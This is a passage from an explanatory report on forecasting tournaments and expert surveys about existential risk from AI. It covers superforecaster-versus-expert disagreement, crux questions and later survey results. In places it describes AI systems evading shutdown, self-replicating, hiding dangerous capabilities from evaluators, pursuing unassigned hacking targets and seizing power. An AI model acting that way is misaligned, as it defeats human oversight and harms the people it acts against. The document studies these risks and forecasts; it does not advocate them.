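| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | about 0.004% | about 0.004% |

Before the tournament, Karger had wondered whether experts would be more pessimistic about everything. The last row is evidence against that. Scientists have a reasonable idea of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. The two groups agreed about risks like this, where the past gives a usable rate, but disagreed about dangers with no such history.

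The groups largely agreed that advanced AI is coming. The experts expected it by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060, under a definition that required a long list of capabilities. They disagreed far more about its effects. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

A survey after the tournament separated the two issues more cleanly by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. The organisers defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a similar degree. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters'. (The starting figures differ from those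 in the table because fewer people answered the survey.)

The teams' written explanations give some idea why. Sceptics emphasised how hard it would be to kill all but 5,000 people. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and others argued that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have no reason to hunt down remote villagers who posed no threat to it. The sceptics also expected regulation or caution to keep dangerous systems out of use. The more worried forecasters expected AI to keep improving quickly, doubted that people would learn to align it with human values, and thought that people would put it in charge of important things anyway because it would be useful.

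Despite these disagreements, the two groups largely agreed on where to direct more resources. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction can still think that too few people are working on the risk.

### Four months of argument

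In their first, private forecasts, AI experts put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end of the tournament, these forecasts had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap had roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' forecast was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

Persuasion may explain little of even this modest convergence. According to figures one reader took from the tournament's report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Dropout can move a median without anyone changing their mind. If five experts say 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, the median is 6%, but it falls to 3% if the two most worried leave. Karger thinks that the people who left would not have moved much and that the final figures are representative, but he told Rodriguez and Harris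 that dropout was a big problem for measuring changes in belief. He puts little weight on the convergence, although it is statistically significant by a conventional test.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and even though they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, saw some in which an expert cited Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion stopped there. In others, someone pointed out a fact that the other person had overlooked, and that person revised a forecast. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, had his main success with a participant who could not see how an AI could ever understand causes. McCluskey pointed him to the work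 of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the participant came to think the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey suspected that the participant had similar doubts that he never described.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, offers a psychological explanation for the deadlock. The deadlock would be puzzling if participants had been ideal reasoners, but less so if they were ordinary people who look for evidence that they are right, and do so more freely when they don't expect a score that could embarrass them. The article reports that people strongly worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future.

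That finding is weaker evidence than it may appear, because someone who honestly thinks the danger is decades away would produce the same pattern. The strongly worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. This finding fits the explanation better, because it means they had not taken in what the other side believed.

Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of every risk. The fifth of AI experts who predicted others best put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. If people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting the world, this favours the sceptics. But superforecasters predicted experts' answers only about as well as experts did, and were better only at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community whose members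 have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may just know each other's habits.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. The institute counts 172 questions in all, rather than the 59 usually mentioned, presumably because it treats each date and sub-question separately.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes how both groups underestimated AI progress. The questions covered three standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). They also covered the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, where AI systems reached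 gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' forecasts were better on all four questions, though they gave one of the events that happened only an 8.6% chance. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That would be impressive if the four results were independent, but they all reflect the fact that language models improved much faster than people expected.

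Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts had expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

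The groups were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters, whether experts or superforecasters, could not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited such rules, since they asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

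The organisers had hoped to use these scores, which measure accuracy over two or three years, to judge the forecasts for 2100. But when the Institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of long-run risk, it found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. Accurate forecasters disagreed about the risk, so a person's accuracy on short-range questions gives no reason to prefer their estimate of the chance of extinction.

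The scores could not separate the two sides because their near-term forecasts had been so similar, so we can't conclude from the scores that both sides are equally likely to be right. Karger had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found hardly any short-run question on which their medians were far apart. For this reason, he had predicted an inconclusive result. Someone who expects AI's growth to level off and someone who expects it to explode may make nearly the same forecasts for the first few years.

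Readers worried about AI may care only about the AI questions, on which the experts forecast more accurately. That accuracy is a reason to consult the experts about AI progress. It is weaker evidence for their views on extinction, because Karger doubted that experts who expected faster growth in AI spending differed much about risk from those who expected slower growth. The superforecasters were also optimistic mainly because of what they expected to happen after AI advanced, so its rapid progress doesn't show whether their optimism was justified.

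Anyone who uses the tournament's forecasts can try both the experts' figures and the superforecasters'. The economist Matt Clancy did this in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), where he examined whether faster scientific progress is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. He calls the forecasts "the gold standard" for estimating such dangers but warns that they may be wrong. His answer depended heavily on which group's figures he used. In such a case, Karger advises being less confident in the answer. He warns against splitting the difference, since the truth could lie outside the range of both groups.

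### Objections to the tournament

Many of the experts came from a community that already took these risks seriously. About 42% of them, against 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible and regards AI as one of the greatest dangers. People who volunteer for a four-month debate about existential risk are also unlikely to be typical of their professions. Karger accepts that he had a convenience sample and would recruit differently another time. He adds that some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part, which would bias the sample in the other direction. That concerns him a little less, because the experts' figures were close to those from earlier expert surveys. Three superforecasters told him that they were staying away because they thought the dangers weren't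 real. If many others felt the same, the superforecasters' median would have been too high. Nobody knows the net effect of this selection among experts and superforecasters.

McCluskey had a different complaint, that none of the experts he met seemed to know much about machine learning. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as they did. He saw only a small part of the tournament, but if the other experts were similar, the experts' 3% estimate may reflect less expertise in AI than the label "domain expert" suggests.

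Participants also criticised the quality of the debate. One recalled a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future. Another spent 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waited more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. McCluskey thought that having 59 questions left too little debate on each, and would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman ability. Karger agrees that there were too many questions. He says some of the conversations he read were excellent, and some were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". But he replies that participants in earlier studies of these risks put in even less effort, and that a critic can always ask for more. The Institute tested the point in a follow-up project, which brought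 together fewer opponents to discuss only AI.

People may not know how to express very small probabilities, which is a problem for both groups' estimates. The organisers put similar questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts'. They then showed the same people the known odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million. When the organisers tried a list without the rarest events, several people picked the lowest number on it, so the second answer is no more trustworthy than the first. Perhaps these people only meant "very unlikely" and took whatever number the question suggested. An employee of the Institute, speaking personally, expected superforecasters and experts to be less easily swayed, since superforecasters are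 used to probabilities and the experts mostly had settled views. That seems likely, but the effect on the public was so large (a factor of 600,000) that even a much weaker one could change the tournament's results. As of 2024 the organisers had not tested either group this way.

The forecasts are also old. Participants last revised them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One estimate soon looked wrong. Superforecasters had expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but by the summer of 2023 a leak suggested that GPT-4 had cost $63 million. Still, when the Institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most did not want to change their forecasts. Alexander tried to estimate how far they should have moved. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% since the summer of 2022.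 A proportional rise would have taken the superforecasters from about 2% to 5%, still well below the experts' 12%. But the answers of a few people in May 2023 can't show what the participants would say after the AI progress of the past three years.

### What resolves in 2030

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including those on US spending on computer research, labor force participation in rich countries, global temperature and the use of nuclear weapons. The forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 will also resolve then. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by that date at 0.01%, so observers will learn almost nothing if none occurs.

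The most interesting question for the AI dispute is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91).

The Institute will also check again whether accurate forecasters hold distinctive views about existential risk, this time using forecasts made about eight years ahead. The longer period allows more time for the two camps' expectations to diverge, but it will help only if their forecasts for 2030 differed, and on most of the shorter-range questions their forecasts did not.

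## An adversarial collaboration between sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed its tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work out together what evidence should settle their dispute. Its 22 participants focused only on AI. The main account is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), and a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger), appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

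### Eleven against eleven

The 11 sceptics came from the tournament. The organisers picked people who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, had explained their forecasts well and seemed easy to work with. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

For the concerned side, the organisers wanted 11 people who were likely to put the risk above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Several recruits had good forecasting records of their own.

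All participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed nine people in ten would not count if humanity later recovered.

Over eight weeks, participants argued on an online forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. In these calls, each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for possible cruxes together. Moderators ran about 35 of the calls. The organisers paid by the hour and asked for 3 to 10 hours a week. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, partly because the sceptics had extra work. They read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind,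 a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent programme on sceptical arguments for the concerned participants.

| Risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments account for little of the change. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they were responding to the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Another had come to think that AI might take over without killing everyone. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, though one of the increases only corrected a typing error.

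### How to rank a crux

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about whether some event would happen by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions, on which each participant spent about ten minutes. Four questions got about an hour each. To compare the questions, the organisers needed a measure of how much an answer would matter.

Write $U$ for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and $C$ for the crux event. Each participant gave three probabilities: $P(U)$, $P(C)$ and $P(U \mid C)$, the risk if the crux event happens. These fix the risk if it doesn't happen, because a consistent forecaster must satisfy

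$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\neg C)\,P(U \mid \neg C)$$

The value of information (VOI) is how much a person should expect to learn about $U$ from the answer to $C$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much better a forecast of $p$ should score than a forecast of $q$, on the logarithmic scale, if $p$ is right:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \log_{10}\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

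$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C) \,\|\, P(U)\big) + P(\neg C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \neg C) \,\|\, P(U)\big)$$

Frankel and Kamenica (2019) show in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* that the Kullback–Leibler divergence can match what information is worth in a decision, whereas no plain distance between the old probability and the new one can. Rosenberg and colleagues also wanted the divergence's logarithms because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

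Suppose Ann is concerned, Bob is a sceptic, and they consider the same crux. Ann gives it a 50% chance of happening, while Bob gives it 10%.

| | Ann's risk estimate | Bob's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
| If the crux event happens | 26% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| If it doesn't | 14% | 0.044% | 13.96 |

Ann's VOI is $0.5 \times 0.0046 + 0.5 \times 0.0053 \approx 0.0049$, and Bob's is about 0.0003. Bob has less to learn because he is already nearly certain. The organisers therefore also divided each VOI by its maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Ann would learn 2.3% of what she could from the question, and Bob 9.5%. In the project's public data, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic with the alias Eve put the risk at 3% whether or not there was a wave of deadly,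 AI-assisted cyberattacks, so her VOI for that question was zero.

A question can teach both people a lot without bringing them closer together. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how far the answer should narrow the gap between two people. If their risk estimates are $a$ and $b$, the gap on the logarithmic scale is $G(a,b) = D(a \,\|\, b) + D(b \,\|\, a)$, and

$$\text{VOD} = G(a,b) - \Big[\bar{P}(C)\,G(a_C, b_C) + \bar{P}(\neg C)\,G(a_{\neg C}, b_{\neg C})\Big]$$

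The subscripts mark each person's estimate once the answer is known. $\bar{P}(C)$ is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, which the organisers calculated from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Ann's odds are 1 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 9, so the compromise is 1 to 3, or 25%. The gap falls from 0.477 to 0.380, so the VOD is about 0.097, or 20% of the original gap. In percentage points, the expected gap falls from 19.9 to 16.8.

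But neither of them believes the 25%. Ann expects a gap of $0.5 \times 25.4 + 0.5 \times 13.96$, or about 19.7 points, which is hardly any change. Her own estimate will end up at 26% or 14%, and those average exactly 20%. Nobody can consistently expect to change their own mind in a given direction. If Ann expected the answer to bring her down to 18% on average, she would already have reason to say 18% today. The only narrowing she can expect comes from Bob, whose estimate she thinks will rise to an average of 0.32%. Bob expects a gap of 15.1 points, because he thinks the event probably won't happen and Ann will then lower her estimate to 14%.

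One sceptic ran into this rule during the project, having put the risk at one in a hundred million but seen about a 50% chance of revising the number within seven years, almost certainly upwards. "Maybe that means my forecast is too low," the sceptic concluded, and multiplied it by ten. The rule also limits how far the sceptics as a group could expect any crux to move them, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%.

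### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement, the first being that the two sides had never properly listened to each other. At the end, they asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides. Many of the answers repeated arguments from the tournament, and each side described the other's case correctly. The concerned knew, for instance, that sceptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong and that the case for alarm is mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the concerned see alignment (making AI reliably pursue human aims) as unsolved and fear that competition will make companies careless. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned were satisfied with the other group.

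This is good evidence that the sceptics' doubts don't come from simple ignorance. They had read the arguments, questioned specialists and worked on the subject for the equivalent of two full-time weeks. But a reader of the summary that the Forecasting Research Institute posted on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned case contained nothing like the first claim on the concerned side's own list, that *survival* would need many things to go right. Only one concerned participant had put it in those words, so the omission may just reflect how the claim was worded. It may also mean that the sceptics could recite the arguments without understanding the overall view behind them.

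### What events before 2030 could change

If the two sides disagreed about risk mainly because they expected different things in the next few years, learning what happened should bring their views on risk closer together. The table shows some of the more informative questions. Each cell gives the concerned group's median first and the sceptics' median second.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
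|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32% / 0.10% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the AI risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 17% / 0.02% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 19% / 0.12% |
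| Top superforecasters expect a technology that could kill everyone to exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 25% / 0.19% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | 24% / 0.10% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so a row need not obey the consistency rule that binds each person.)

Most of the concerned group's top questions were about alignment, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and about AI systems visibly seizing power. The sceptics' focus makes sense if they mainly doubt that an AI could kill everyone and that it would try. Solving alignment would cut the concerned group's median estimate to 2% and leave the sceptics' median unchanged.

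For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This may be reasonable rather than herd behaviour, because if people whose judgment you trust become worried, they have probably seen something worrying. But participants, especially the sceptics, didn't extend this trust outside their own group. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered whether alignment researchers would change their minds said the answer wouldn't affect them at all. One sceptic, under the alias Gus, said these researchers think very differently and hadn't convinced him so far, so the effect would depend on why they had changed their minds.

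Some popular topics had zero value for the median participant on each side: faster American economic growth, compulsory testing of AI systems and a partisan split over AI.

The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, this question was expected to narrow the gap most in 49.

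Even so, this crux was expected to close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found the capabilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so they would disagree more. If evaluators didn't find them, Yael would go down to 19.4%. The compromise probability of a positive finding was 22%, so the second case was more likely and the gap was expected to narrow slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues put the remaining gap at 21.48 points, but they seem to have got this by applying the 5.35% reduction, measured on the logarithmic scale, to the gap in percentage points. Averaging the gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, so the crux would be expected to close about one point of the original 22.7.

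Yael wouldn't expect even that 5%. She gave a positive finding a 31.5% chance, and at that probability the expected gap stays at 22.7. The 5% appears only when the calculation uses a compromise between Yael's and Blake's probabilities for the finding. The question about alignment researchers, which the project identified as the most likely to push the sides apart, also depends on this compromise. It widens the gap for the typical pair only because the compromise probability is lower than the concerned person's own.

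The concerned disagreed about whether a positive finding should make them more worried. Five of them would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 points, but Ume would go from 60% to 3%, arguing that a dangerous AI clever enough to do these things would also be clever enough to hide them, so a model that displayed them would probably be well behaved. Kim, a sceptic, would go from 0.02% to 5%, picturing a self-copying AI that spread like a virus and nobody could hunt down.

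By late 2026, AI had moved some way towards what the question describes. Models could take over a simulated company network from start to finish, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody gave them. The attack was the kind of real-world demonstration the sceptics had asked for. But the question requires more than hacking, and an evaluator must find all three abilities, under real or nearly real conditions, by 31 December 2030.

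The crux's wording could also leave observers disagreeing about whether it had resolved, even if they agreed on everything a model had done. On the forum LessWrong, where the Forecasting Research Institute posted its summary, a commenter asked what counts as avoiding deactivation. It might be enough for an AI to rent servers from several companies and start a new copy whenever one goes down. Or the AI might have to break into secure private computing clusters and run there, which the commenter thought would take a team of human engineers.

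A negative answer to the METR question would leave the median concerned participant at 23%, and a positive one would leave the median sceptic at 1%. This question alone therefore can't settle the dispute, though all the questions together might. The organisers never asked how people would react to several surprising events at once, and the effects may not simply add up, because a world with one alarming event is more likely to have others. The finding that short-term expectations explain little of the disagreement therefore holds only for each question separately.

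The answers were also unstable. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said such disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour, the median was 17%, below where it had started, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Perhaps with more time people saw that a frightening accident could also lead to regulation. With 11 people on each side, chance could also affect the results. When the organisers redrew their samples at random to test the rankings' stability, only a few questions reliably kept their rank.

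### A thousand years instead of eighty

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a world in which life in the typical country rates below 4 out of 10.

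| When one of these outcomes first happens because of AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a total risk of 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. (The sceptics' three earlier medians add up to almost 40% rather than 30%, because medians from different people need not be consistent.) The main lesson 80,000 Hours drew from the project was that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe if they look far enough ahead.

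The two groups also gave very different dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the future. The median date was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and thought AI would take much longer to master the physical world than mental work. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% among the concerned.

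So some of the disagreement is about timing. It still matters a lot in practice, because someone who expects AI to take charge in 2450 can leave most of the safety work to later generations. The agreement over a thousand years also depends on the broad definition of a bad outcome. The median probability that powerful AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12% among the concerned and about 0.02% among the sceptics. The groups still differed widely when the organisers asked about an outcome with survivors, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100. The concerned said 32% and the sceptics 1%.

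One long-range question shows how hard it is to find evidence that both sides would interpret the same way. The concerned gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Every concerned participant gave a higher probability than any sceptic. But the participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would raise the risk, because the AI behind it would be so powerful. Eight thought it would lower it, because people would evidently have got that AI under control. The other four saw no effect.

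### Two starting points

To Rosenberg and colleagues, the remaining disagreement seemed to be a difference in worldview. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and elaborate predictions usually fail. The concerned tended to start from the observation that many other species died out after a more intelligent one, *Homo sapiens*, arrived.

Teshi, a concerned participant, described the difference as one between assuming success and assuming failure. If there are five steps, each with a 50% chance, and extinction requires all five, its probability is $0.5^5$, or about 3%. If survival requires all five, the probability of extinction is about 97%. Both calculations are correct, so the disagreement must be about which outcome requires all the steps. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether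 it is more extraordinary to claim that humanity will die out or that it will go on living safely beside something much cleverer than itself.

The worldview explanation fits what participants wrote, but the project tested it least. Rosenberg and colleagues say that a detailed analysis was beyond its scope, and they arrived at this explanation partly because the others left so much of the disagreement unexplained. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that if the concerned trust long theoretical arguments on every subject, that is a difference in worldview, but if they trust them only about AI, it could be special pleading. Nobody has checked how the same people reason about other subjects, such as economic policy, though the organisers list that among the studies they would like to see.

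### Objections

Open Philanthropy paid for the project, its staff recommended many of the concerned participants, and a panel of its researchers would decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. This gave one funder with a known interest in AI risk a lot of influence. The organisers used the recommendations to find people who could argue the case well, because critics of the tournament had said that its experts couldn't. But this means the 20% is the view of a hand-picked group and doesn't represent AI researchers in general.

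The choice of sceptics may matter more. Nine of the 11 were generalists, so the project compared concerned specialists with unconcerned forecasters. A leading AI researcher who is sceptical, such as Yann LeCun, might have produced different cruxes. Such a researcher might also have been more persuasive to the concerned group than sceptics who said they lacked the expertise to judge some technical questions.

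Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum also argued over who bears the burden of proof. One suggested that the concerned need longer arguments because nobody has ever built an AI that could wipe out humanity, so they have to explain why the future will be different, while sceptics can point to history. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, however good the excuse for making them. This commenter thought that if such an argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, that is a very strong sign that it isn't good enough. The commenter also suspected that the concerned have more to lose by giving up, since being right would make them some of the most important people in history.

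This argument has some merit, but a good short-range record is weak evidence of skill at forecasting 2100. The appeal to history is also weaker than it looks, because the sceptics themselves gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all valuable mental work by 2100. Nothing like that has happened before, so both sides expect a break with precedent and disagree about what would follow.

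The participants hardly changed their views in two months of discussion, but that doesn't show that either side was irrational. Reasonable people can respond to the same argument in the same way and end up further apart. Suppose Ann and Bob both accept that a new argument doubles the odds of catastrophe. Ann goes from 20% to 33% and Bob from 0.1% to 0.2%, so the gap grows from about 20 percentage points to 33. Bob would need evidence that multiplied his odds by about 250 to reach 20%, and a discussion of facts that were mostly already public is unlikely to provide it.

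A harder question is why the sceptics gave so little weight to the other side's disagreement. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the concerned are right to put the risk at 20% should put it at 2% or more. A forecast of 0.12% implies at most a 0.6% chance that they are right, which is very confident for people who kept stressing how uncertain such forecasts are. The concerned don't face the same problem, since someone who finds 40% and almost zero equally plausible will say 20%. A sceptic could answer that there are many confident prophecies of doom, and that giving each a 10% chance of being right would make the end of the world look almost certain. The strength of this answer depends on whether the case for AI risk is better than the case for those other prophecies, which is what the two groups disagreed about in the first place.

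Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much of the deadlock came from reasoning and how much from motives, personality or social ties. They noticed that sceptics met deadlines more often and answered email more readily, which is useful to know when running such a project but is little help in understanding AI.

### Was it worth it?

People who have done adversarial collaborations on other subjects rarely report a conversion either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars who had worked on 13 such projects, mostly in the social sciences. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar said people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". None said the results favoured the other side, and five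 complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough.

Most respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project, largely because they had to agree on methods with someone who wanted a different result. Serious quarrels were rare, though, and most thought the research was better than their usual work. Of the 29 respondents, 27 would do it again, nine of them only in the right circumstances. The sample favoured the method, since Isch and colleagues had written to 87 people and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Tetlock, who also worked on the AI project, has long promoted the method.

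The scholars recommended a neutral referee, opponents who are willing to learn, and a written record of everyone's predictions before the results come in. The AI project had all of these to some degree, but it lacked an experiment. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe the method as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Two psychologists who disagree about memory can run a study and have data within months, but the AI participants could only agree on what to look for in the years up to 2030.

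The participants left an unusually detailed record of what should change their minds, and most of the questions resolve in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues will then be able to see which side forecast the decade better, and anyone who can reach the participants can ask whether they changed their estimates as much as they said they would. There is already some reason to doubt those predictions, since the concerned often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several lowered them within weeks because politicians had started to pay attention.

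## Two expert surveys of 2026 that seem to contradict each other

In June 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland announced that 272 experts had given 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nobody takes new precautions. The median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed the same month put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Even the 1% estimate is less than a tenth of what experts in the first survey gave to most single risks. Much of the gap comes from the surveys' different definitions of catastrophe.

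### Three anonymous rounds

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 10% figures, used the Delphi method. Experts in a Delphi study answer a questionnaire separately, read an anonymous summary of the others' answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for famous or forceful people to sway the rest, and answering again lets anyone who misread a definition correct the mistake. But experts may also drift towards the group's answer just because it is the group's answer.

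This study ran from September to November 2025. For each risk, participants split 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new AI-specific precautions, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. In later rounds, they saw histograms of the group's ratings and other people's anonymous comments, and some argued back. One wrote that people who get toxic content out of chatbots mostly provoke it and "aren't clueless victims". The form was pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, so anyone short of time could leave them unchanged. Of the 272 participants, 214 finished all three rounds.

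People rated only the risks they claimed to know about. The table shows four of the risks they judged most severe, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk | People who rated it | Mean chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
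| Centralisation of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

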